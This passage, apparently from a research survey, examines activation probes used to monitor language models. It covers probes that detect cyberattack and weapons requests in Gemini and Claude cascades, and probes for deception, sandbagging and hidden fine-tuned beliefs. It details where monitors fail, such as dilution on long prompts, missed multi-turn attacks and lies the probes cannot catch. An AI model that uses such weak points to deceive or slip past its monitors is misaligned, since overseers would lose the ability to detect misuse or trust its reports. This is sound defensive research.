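| Attention | 3.97 | 2.00 | −0.93 | −0.09 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Highest ten-token average | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.30 |

A mean-pooling probe detects a ten-token attack in a text of 20 tokens but misses it in one of 1,000, because the 990 harmless tokens dominate the average. An attention-pooling probe works on longer texts, but it also fails at 100,000 tokens, because the harmless tokens together get far more weight than the attack, even though each gets little.

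Taking the maximum solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If each token in a harmless text has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm over n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 100,000, that is about 1% for 1,000 tokens, 63% for 100,000, and almost 100% for 900,000.

Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum removes the isolated peak and keeps the signal from the attack. The EMA with α = 0.5 does not remove the peak, because it gives that single token half the weight. Rolling-window attention could also fail. If the peak had 148 times the weight of its neighbours, its window would score 5.6. This method therefore helps only if the probe learns in training to give such tokens little weight or a low score.

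In practice, false peaks often come from suggestive words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which most of the probes it compares flag harmless discussion of game strategy because they respond to keywords.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Averaging makes more sense when the probe is detecting a property of a whole conversation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

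All the original training examples were synthetic. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous messages and those that a simple classifier could identify from a few words.

They tested the probes on six existing datasets. Five were natural: medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, texts about mental health, and two collections of prompts and conversations about possible harm. The sixth consisted of synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools. GPT-4o labelled all six too, so a probe could score well partly by reproducing the way GPT-4o classifies high stakes. The researchers labelled samples by hand and found that GPT-4o's labels matched people's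 about as closely as people's labels matched one another, and sometimes more closely.

Attention pooling, mean pooling and a variant that weights each token by its own score did best overall, with small differences between them. Maximum-based rules did almost as well as these three on one of the medical datasets, perhaps because a few specific words reveal the stakes there. Reading only the last token did worst overall.

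McKenzie and colleagues compared these probes with language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some prompted and others fine-tuned on the same synthetic data. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. The probes beat the 1-billion-parameter models and several models of 8 to 12 billion, but a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama and the largest prompted models did better. The gap was clearer at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

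The probe's advantage is that it needs little computation. An attention probe computes two dot products with an activation of 8,192 coordinates, which takes about 16,000 operations per token by the researchers' count. A monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs over eight million times as many. These figures leave out the computation that produces the activations, which is reasonable only if the operator is already running the target model on the same text.

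Training the probes on additional labelled examples from the setting where they would be used narrowed the gap in accuracy. Adding 32 examples noticeably improved the probes, and with more they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so this result shows that probes can adapt with little extra data but does not establish whether they adapt better than language models.

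Some of the errors match the numerical example. The attention probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

### Google's test on Gemini prompts

Requests for help with a cyberattack are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security requests. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect them in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without using the model's output.

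The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The researchers left out long inputs on purpose and tested the probes on nine datasets, all of which differed from the training data in some way:

- ordinary coding prompts, both short and padded with code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens
- "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks, as single prompts and as longer conversations
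- attacks in short prompts, in conversations that gradually become malicious, and in long prompts, where the request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository
- disguised attacks, using either known tricks or stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro

To compare monitors on one scale, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard negatives 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how much it matters not to block ordinary users. The published totals follow from averaging the error rates within each group:

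weighted error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 5 × misses + 2 × hard-negative false alarms) / 57

When Gemini 2.5 Flash itself judges the text, for example, the three averages are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives a weighted error of 2.04%. For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and set each copy's threshold to minimise the weighted error on separate validation prompts. They then tested the copy with the lowest validation error.

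| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 13.51% | 6.06% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 20.85% | 13.42% | 2.21% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 29.34% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
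| Rolling-window attention, switched to MultiMax for testing | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 22.01% | 1.73% | 2.50% |
| Probe from automated search | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 32.05% | 4.76% | 2.53% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 26.25% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 35.91% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (text) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 27.41% | 55.41% | 3.71% |
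| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 30.50% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 63.32% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Linear, EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 5.41% | 1.73% | 8.63% |

The results for long prompts follow the pattern in the numerical example. Mean pooling misses 99.13% of attacks and plain attention misses 87.88%, although both catch most attacks in short prompts. MultiMax and the EMA catch nearly all the long attacks, but they flag 7.76% and 13.55% of ordinary long prompts. The selected probe misses 3.03% of the long attacks and flags 1.23% of the ordinary long prompts (ten of 812). Length also affects text monitors. Flash Lite, the cheapest of the three Gemini models, misses over half of the long attacks.

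Pooling helps less with attacks spread over several turns. The selected probe misses about a quarter of them, roughly twice as many as Flash. The EMA probe misses only 5.41%, but it also flags 75% of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe flags fewer of these conversations than Flash (11% against 20%) and fewer harmless single prompts about security (7% against 14%).

Flash has a lower weighted error than every probe. The best probe trained only on short inputs has an error of 2.50%, but the researchers preferred the one at 2.64% because its results varied less between training runs. They could not reliably rank their best probes, though all of these clearly beat the linear ones.

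The ranking of probes and language models also depends on the weight given to each kind of error. When the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. They could raise the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, but Flash gave only yes-or-no answers and had no threshold to adjust. With the higher threshold, however, the probe missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as before. An operator therefore has to decide how much each kind of error matters before comparing monitors.

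Training on long inputs remedies dilution, cutting the share of long attacks that plain attention missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. But this training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of Google's chips and software has to keep moving them in and out. Changing the pooling rule achieved most of the improvement without this expense.

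The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at a form of maximum pooling. The researchers trained the resulting probe only on short inputs, but the search scored candidates partly on long ones, so the probe's performance on long prompts is weaker evidence that it generalises.

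Rolling windows are not the best choice for every task. On nine public classification tasks whose training and test examples came from the same source, plain attention had a median AUROC of 0.983 and rolling-window attention 0.979. The choice of pooling rule mattered much more when probes were used on inputs far longer than those they were trained on. Determined adversaries remain a problem for both probes and text monitors.

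### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can flag many more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. Among a million short prompts, the selected Gemini probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Few operators would accept blocking a user for every flag, but they might be willing to have a language model check the flagged prompts.

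A cascade combines the two monitors. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe scores every prompt and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, determine what happens next:

- score ≤ τ₁: let the prompt through
- τ₁ < score < τ₂: ask the language model and follow its answer
- score ≥ τ₂: flag the prompt

With thresholds of 1 and 3, for example, a prompt scoring 0.2 goes through, one scoring 4 is flagged, and one scoring 2 goes to the language model. The extra compute depends almost entirely on how much text scores between the thresholds.

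To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with a policy that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify more of the prompts, working inward from the lowest scores, which it labels harmless, and the highest, which it labels attacks. At each step, they choose the option that adds the least error per language model call saved. Using the probe can reduce the error, because it is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. The thresholds are fitted to past examples, so their performance on new traffic is not formally guaranteed.

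The selected probe combined with Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone (2.04%), at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The study reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

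McKenzie and colleagues tested a different rule on high-stakes conversations, sending the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaging the two scores. Checking 40% of cases with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama worked as well as checking all of them with it. Adding a language model sometimes helped even when it was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, which compares simple probes with text classifiers, likewise reports that their errors are uncorrelated.

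The median rule would need to change for live traffic. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between high-stakes cases and the rest. When nearly every conversation is harmless, the median score is that of a typical harmless conversation, so the rule would use the language model on cases that are not in doubt.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's system also starts with a probe, but it reads the answer as well as the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation throughout generation. If its score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to a text classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task. The decision then depends on both:

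final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In Google's cascade, the probe can flag a prompt by itself if its score is high enough. In Anthropic's, the probe can clear a conversation by itself, but the system refuses one only after the classifier has also scored it.

The probe reads all of the model's layers. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe performed worse as the researchers removed layers from its input. Kramár and colleagues did not test multi-layer probes. Using a single layer let them save the activations once and quickly try many designs, while saving every layer would have multiplied the storage needed.

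Anthropic's researchers also changed how the probe learns. Each training conversation has one label, although a harmful answer may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. A standard training loss treats every token equally, so it pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that shared beginning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first average the score over 16 tokens, which reduces the effect of isolated peaks. They then weight each position t by its averaged score z̄ₜ:

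weight at t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here τ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can give the harmless beginning of a harmful conversation a low score without penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it. Both changes helped, and using them together worked best. In operation, an exponential moving average (EMA) replaces the 16-token average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

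The researchers ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a monitor makes decisions without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That figure includes any refusals of harmful requests, so the system would have refused harmless requests in at most 0.05% of traffic. If it had refused everything the probe passed to the classifier, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals.

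The researchers compared this system with three that use only text classifiers:

| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

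The system with the probe uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier. A cascade of text classifiers, together with newer models and more efficient software, had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, and replacing the small classifier with a probe reduced it by a further factor of about 8. The system with the probe also refuses slightly more traffic than either earlier system.

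Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to the compute for running the model, compared with 23.7% for the original system. The original system also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

The probe was fast, and on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information it performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned Haiku classifier, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the Haiku classifier with a smaller text classifier, because the two text classifiers' rankings tended to agree more closely than the probe's and the Haiku classifier's did.

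The error rates at Google and Anthropic are not comparable. Cyberattacks resemble much ordinary coding work, while requests about weapons stand out more. Google also measured errors on chosen test sets, while Anthropic measured the share of real traffic refused.

### Probes that carry a memory forward

The pooling rules so far either ignore token order or look back over a few tokens. A recurrent probe instead keeps a running state and learns what to retain. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe's state has 128 numbers, and at each token the probe uses the activation to calculate how much of each number to replace. This works somewhat like an EMA with a learned α that varies from token to token.

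The researchers trained this probe on more than a million labelled passages from long conversations with agents. Each passage is a single request, action or explanation, so the probe could learn to tell a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. Unlike the Gemini probes, it reads both the user's messages and the model's output. The researchers compared it with a small neural network that scores each token separately, an attention probe, and three language models that read the text. The table includes Kimi K3, the best of the three language models at finding harmful passages. The researchers set every threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and calibrated the language models separately on coding sessions.

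| Monitor | Harmful passages found | Harmless passages flagged | Harmful conversations found | Harmless coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 0.56% |
| Token-by-token network | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 0.65% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3 (text) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 0.03% |

The recurrent probe finds 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 only 72.7%, but the shares of harmful conversations they find differ by less than two percentage points. A probe's memory is therefore most useful to an operator who wants to intervene at a particular moment. The simpler probes do nearly as well for deciding which conversations to review afterwards.

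The comparison also gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on a million examples labelled by a language model that made several calls for each passage. Kimi K3 had one call per passage and no training for the task. It still flagged only about one of 3,217 harmless coding sessions taken from real use, while the recurrent probe flagged 18, although Kimi K3 judged each session as a whole and the probe had to judge every token as it arrived. On isolated requests, all three language models separated harmful from harmless better than the recurrent probe when few false alarms were allowed. An operator whose main concern is to avoid interrupting ordinary users therefore still has reason to add a text monitor as a second stage after the probe.

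Alfano and colleagues also measured how much a probe slows a working system, which is more than a count of its operations suggests. Their software held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four. The delay came from scheduling and waiting for scores, so a simpler pooling rule would not remove it.

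Performance varied more with the source of the conversations than with the choice among the better architectures. With the same threshold for both sources, the recurrent probe caught 97.8% of harmful conversations from the researchers' synthetic attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. On conversations from deployment, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.9%, even though its training data included both kinds.

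## Choosing training examples and testing on new kinds of behaviour

A probe's training examples can matter more than its architecture. Training finds a direction that separates one set of activations from another, whatever makes them differ. If a deception probe's deceptive examples also differ from its honest ones in topic, tone or instructions, the probe may detect that difference instead, and it will still score well on test examples with the same flaw. Deception is hard to probe for because a lie and an honest answer can use exactly the same words.

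### Contrasting instructions

Natural examples of a model lying are scarce, so researchers usually produce their own. The standard method is the contrastive instruction pair, in which the same factual statement appears once after a prompt asking for honesty and once after a prompt asking for deception. Bajwa and Poesio also used this method. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on such pairs, adapting a method from Zou and colleagues.

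The probe reads neither the prompt nor the end of the statement, as in Bajwa and Poesio's version. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The blue whale is the", which a model that intends to lie could still continue with "smallest".

These precautions do not stop every leak, because attention heads carry information from the prompt into the activations of later tokens. The prompt is the only thing that differs within a pair, so everything the probe can learn comes from it. The probe could learn to detect an intention to deceive, but it could also learn to detect the mention of deception or the kind of character the model is playing. Leaving out more tokens would not separate these possibilities, so the developer needs examples in which these features do not all occur together.

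When a model lies without being told to, probes may be useful only on the tokens of its answer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe on the answer's tokens separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.981, while a probe on the last token of the prompt reached only 0.604.

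### From simple facts to Liars' Bench

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe only on simple facts, then tested it in very different situations. In one, the model acts as a trader who has used insider information and must decide whether to admit it. In another, the model receives a prompt to underperform deliberately on some tasks, which researchers call sandbagging. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests such as these.

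The original results for catching lies at a fixed threshold were less reliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe averages its scores over a whole answer. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of role-play lies at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate, down from 96%. The mistake does not affect AUROC.

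Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to cover more kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, give the scores of the benchmark's instruction-pair probe for Llama-3.3-70B on six of the datasets:

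| Dataset | Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Persuading a user of something false about the model itself | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Giving false answers about the world when the prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Concealing the use of insider information | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning to know and hide it | 0.45 |
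| Harm-pressure choice | Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denying knowledge of the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

The probe does well when the prompt encourages the model to deceive, as the training prompts did. The prompts in the two harm-pressure datasets don't encourage deception, and the model apparently lies to avoid helping with something dangerous.

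Some of the failures may come from the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues asked a model without the usual refusals to check the answers that the harm-pressure choice dataset treats as correct for Llama. It disagreed with 34% of these answers in the examples labelled as lies and 13% in those labelled as honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but if it is often right, many of the responses labelled as lies are correct answers.

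The score of 0.12 has a different explanation. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most of the 2,000 honest answers claim to know. Al Zami and colleagues found that simply checking whether an answer is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916, without using any activations. A probe that happens to give denials low scores for lying will therefore do far worse than chance, while a probe can appear to work just because it gives them high scores.

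With nearly the same training recipe, the researchers' probe scored 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Random directions at layer 40 often did nearly as well, with the central 95% of their scores extending up to 0.926. Neither a very low nor a very high score on this dataset is good evidence about lying.

To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer." These included 78 lies and 112 honest denials. The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.779. This was still above the 0.733 reached by random directions, so some signal remained, though the lies and honest denials still answered different questions.

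### A stress test with characters who assert falsehoods

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for similar flaws in eight earlier probes. They had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a member of the ruling party in Orwell's *1984*. Each model also answered the same yes-or-no questions as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions that every model answered correctly as an assistant and falsely in character, and one of them checked the results by hand. This left 8,916 answers.

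Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt and scored them again.

They also built three tests in which truth and a possible correlate point in opposite directions:

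- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward false answers, so the model is more likely to write a false answer than a true one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but does not tell the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's answer is either "(13)" or "[11]".

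The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A high score means that the probe ranks true answers as more honest than false ones.

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
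| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe from the stress test | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when the prompts no longer differed. The scores of the two probes trained on true and false statements in otherwise identical contexts barely changed. However, all the earlier probes in the table failed the compliance test, and most nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed instructions as more honest.

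The new probe is also linear, but its training examples separate truth from obedience. Some are true and false factual statements, both affirmative and negated. In the others, a system prompt tells the model to answer every question incorrectly, and the researchers insert both the correct and the incorrect answer. The label depends only on whether the answer is true. Because the incorrect answer is both the obedient one and by far the more likely one, the probe can't fit the labels by detecting obedience or likelihood instead of truth.

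The perfect scores on the three correlate tests are weaker evidence than the 0.976 score, because the researchers designed the training data with those correlates in mind. Passing the tests does not rule out other correlates. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

Whether these are failures depends on what the operator wants to catch. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the user asked it to play a flat-earther. They reason that the user sees the same false claim either way. An operator who cares only about intended deception might not want an alarm when the model is playing a role. A probe for false statements may also miss an answer that misleads by omission but contains only true statements.

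### One probe for all lies, or one for each kind

If a contrast in the training prompt determines what a probe detects, different prompts should produce different probes. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by training 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different system prompts, factual statements, layers and token selections. The choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the token selection. On Llama-3.3-70B, it explained 71.0%.

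The researchers conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the subject of the lie. But we would also expect this result if the probes were detecting the instruction, which is the only difference within a training pair. The share of variance attributed to each factor also depends on how much the researchers varied that factor. They used widely differing prompts, but all their training statements were short facts, so we can infer little from the 2.5% figure about the effect of training on a different kind of text.

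They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The original prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The average rose to 0.721 when the researchers chose a single probe using a small validation set, and to 0.797 when they chose the best of the 16 kinds separately for each dataset.

The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers chose each probe using the labels of the same dataset on which they reported its score. An operator does not have these labels for new conversations, and usually does not know which kind of deception to expect. Choosing the highest of many scores also tends to overstate performance, because measurement errors make some probes look better than they are. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, with independent measurement errors of about 0.03, the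 highest measured score would average about 0.75.

Luck does not explain the whole gain. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception and tested the probe with the corresponding prompt on it. That probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the original probe in 12. An operator worried about one known kind of deception may therefore benefit from a specialised probe, but the experiment does not show that they would gain 0.108 in ordinary use.

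Even the best specialised probes left much room for improvement on some datasets. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, the original probe scored 0.374 and the best specialised one 0.697. On sandbagging, the scores were 0.518 and 0.657. Probes trained directly on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained information that the probes had not learned to use from the instruction pairs.

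Cooney and colleagues tried training data from the same project on 31 models and found no overall benefit. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B. A prompt that improves a probe for one model may need retesting on another.

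### Which kinds of deception transfer

In Luikham's experiment, spontaneous deception made better training data than instructed deception. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed deception, almost matching the 1.000 of a probe trained on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

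The difference was much larger when probes had to identify the kind of lie. A probe trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it classified nearly all honest answers correctly. A probe could therefore be useful for detecting lies in general but misidentify their type. The study covers one model. GPT-5 mini wrote the scenarios, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which spontaneous answers were deceptive.

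Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes separately on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and on a mixture of all three. They found no consistent order, though they had expected fabrications to be easiest to detect. At the shallower of two layers, exaggerations were the best training data for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for denied knowledge. At the deeper layer, the order changed. The mixture was never the best. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the lack of a consistently best type matters more than the individual rankings.

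Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for such uneven transfer. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes worked well on one another's data but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt asks for a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

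A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so a shared direction exists. A probe trained on only one kind of truth may not find it, because narrower directions also separate its training examples. The result does not show that training on a mixture helps a probe detect new kinds of lie, because the researchers tested the joint probe only on datasets that had supplied some of its training examples.

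Ying and colleagues could predict transfer by comparing the directions of two probes, provided they took account of how the test activations vary. If a and b are the two sets of weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, the similarity is:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But if the activations vary independently, with a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes' weights differ only on the second axis, where activations vary much less, so the probes rank most cases alike.

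In the researchers' data, this measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Al Zami and colleagues later found 67% and 41% for their own directions. Computing the measure requires a good probe for the new behaviour, which in turn requires labelled examples of that behaviour. A developer who has those examples could measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The measure therefore helps explain why a probe failed, but it cannot predict how a probe will perform on a behaviour that nobody has sampled.

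Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find the part shared across kinds of deception without using labels from the new task. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play lies. The probe scored 0.874 when the model had to confirm an earlier lie about insider trading, 0.706 when the model first reported its trade, and 0.606 on sandbagging. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model read the most extreme examples on each component and rated how likely that component was to help detect deception elsewhere. It gave low ratings to components that mostly reflected topic or phrasing.

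A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions scored 0.881 on the first insider-trading report but 0.662 on sandbagging. The researchers reached 0.929 and 0.832 by using labels from the new tasks to choose components, so these scores are again upper bounds.

Probes may transfer more easily to a new language than to a new kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

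### Models trained to lie

A model may also lie because of its training, with nothing in the prompt to reveal it. This is hard to test because a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may repeat it out of habit. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One had learned that its user was female. It chose feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only conversations in which the reasoning showed the belief. The activation-based detectors they tested did not use the reasoning.

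The median balanced accuracy of the instruction-pair probe fell from 0.85 on lies elicited by prompts to 0.52 on these models. The "Did you lie?" probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no when that question follows its answer, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model reading the written reasoning reached 0.82, although the selection of conversations gave it an advantage.

To find the reason for the decline, the researchers gave an ordinary model the gender secret in its prompt instead of training it in. The instruction-pair probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50, so it could not detect this kind of lie whether the secret was prompted or trained in. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

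### Text that the target model did not write

In instruction pairs, the software inserts an answer that the target model did not write. Researchers call such training text off-policy, and text the model generated itself on-policy. In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied probes for eight behaviours. They found that off-policy training text can make a probe generalise less well, and that the decline was largest for deception probes when the subject domain also changed.

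One reason for the harm is that inserted text can be unlikely in a way that depends on the label. For example, a true statement is unlikely after an instruction to lie. A probe can learn to detect that unlikelihood, which is absent when the model writes its own lie.

Al Zami and colleagues compared an instruction-pair probe with one trained on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies. The probe trained on Llama's answers had an average AUROC of 0.878 over five Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for the instruction-pair probe. Its training data were also larger and more varied, so using Llama's own answers may not explain the whole gain. It did worse on the identical denials of knowledge, scoring 0.686 compared with 0.779.

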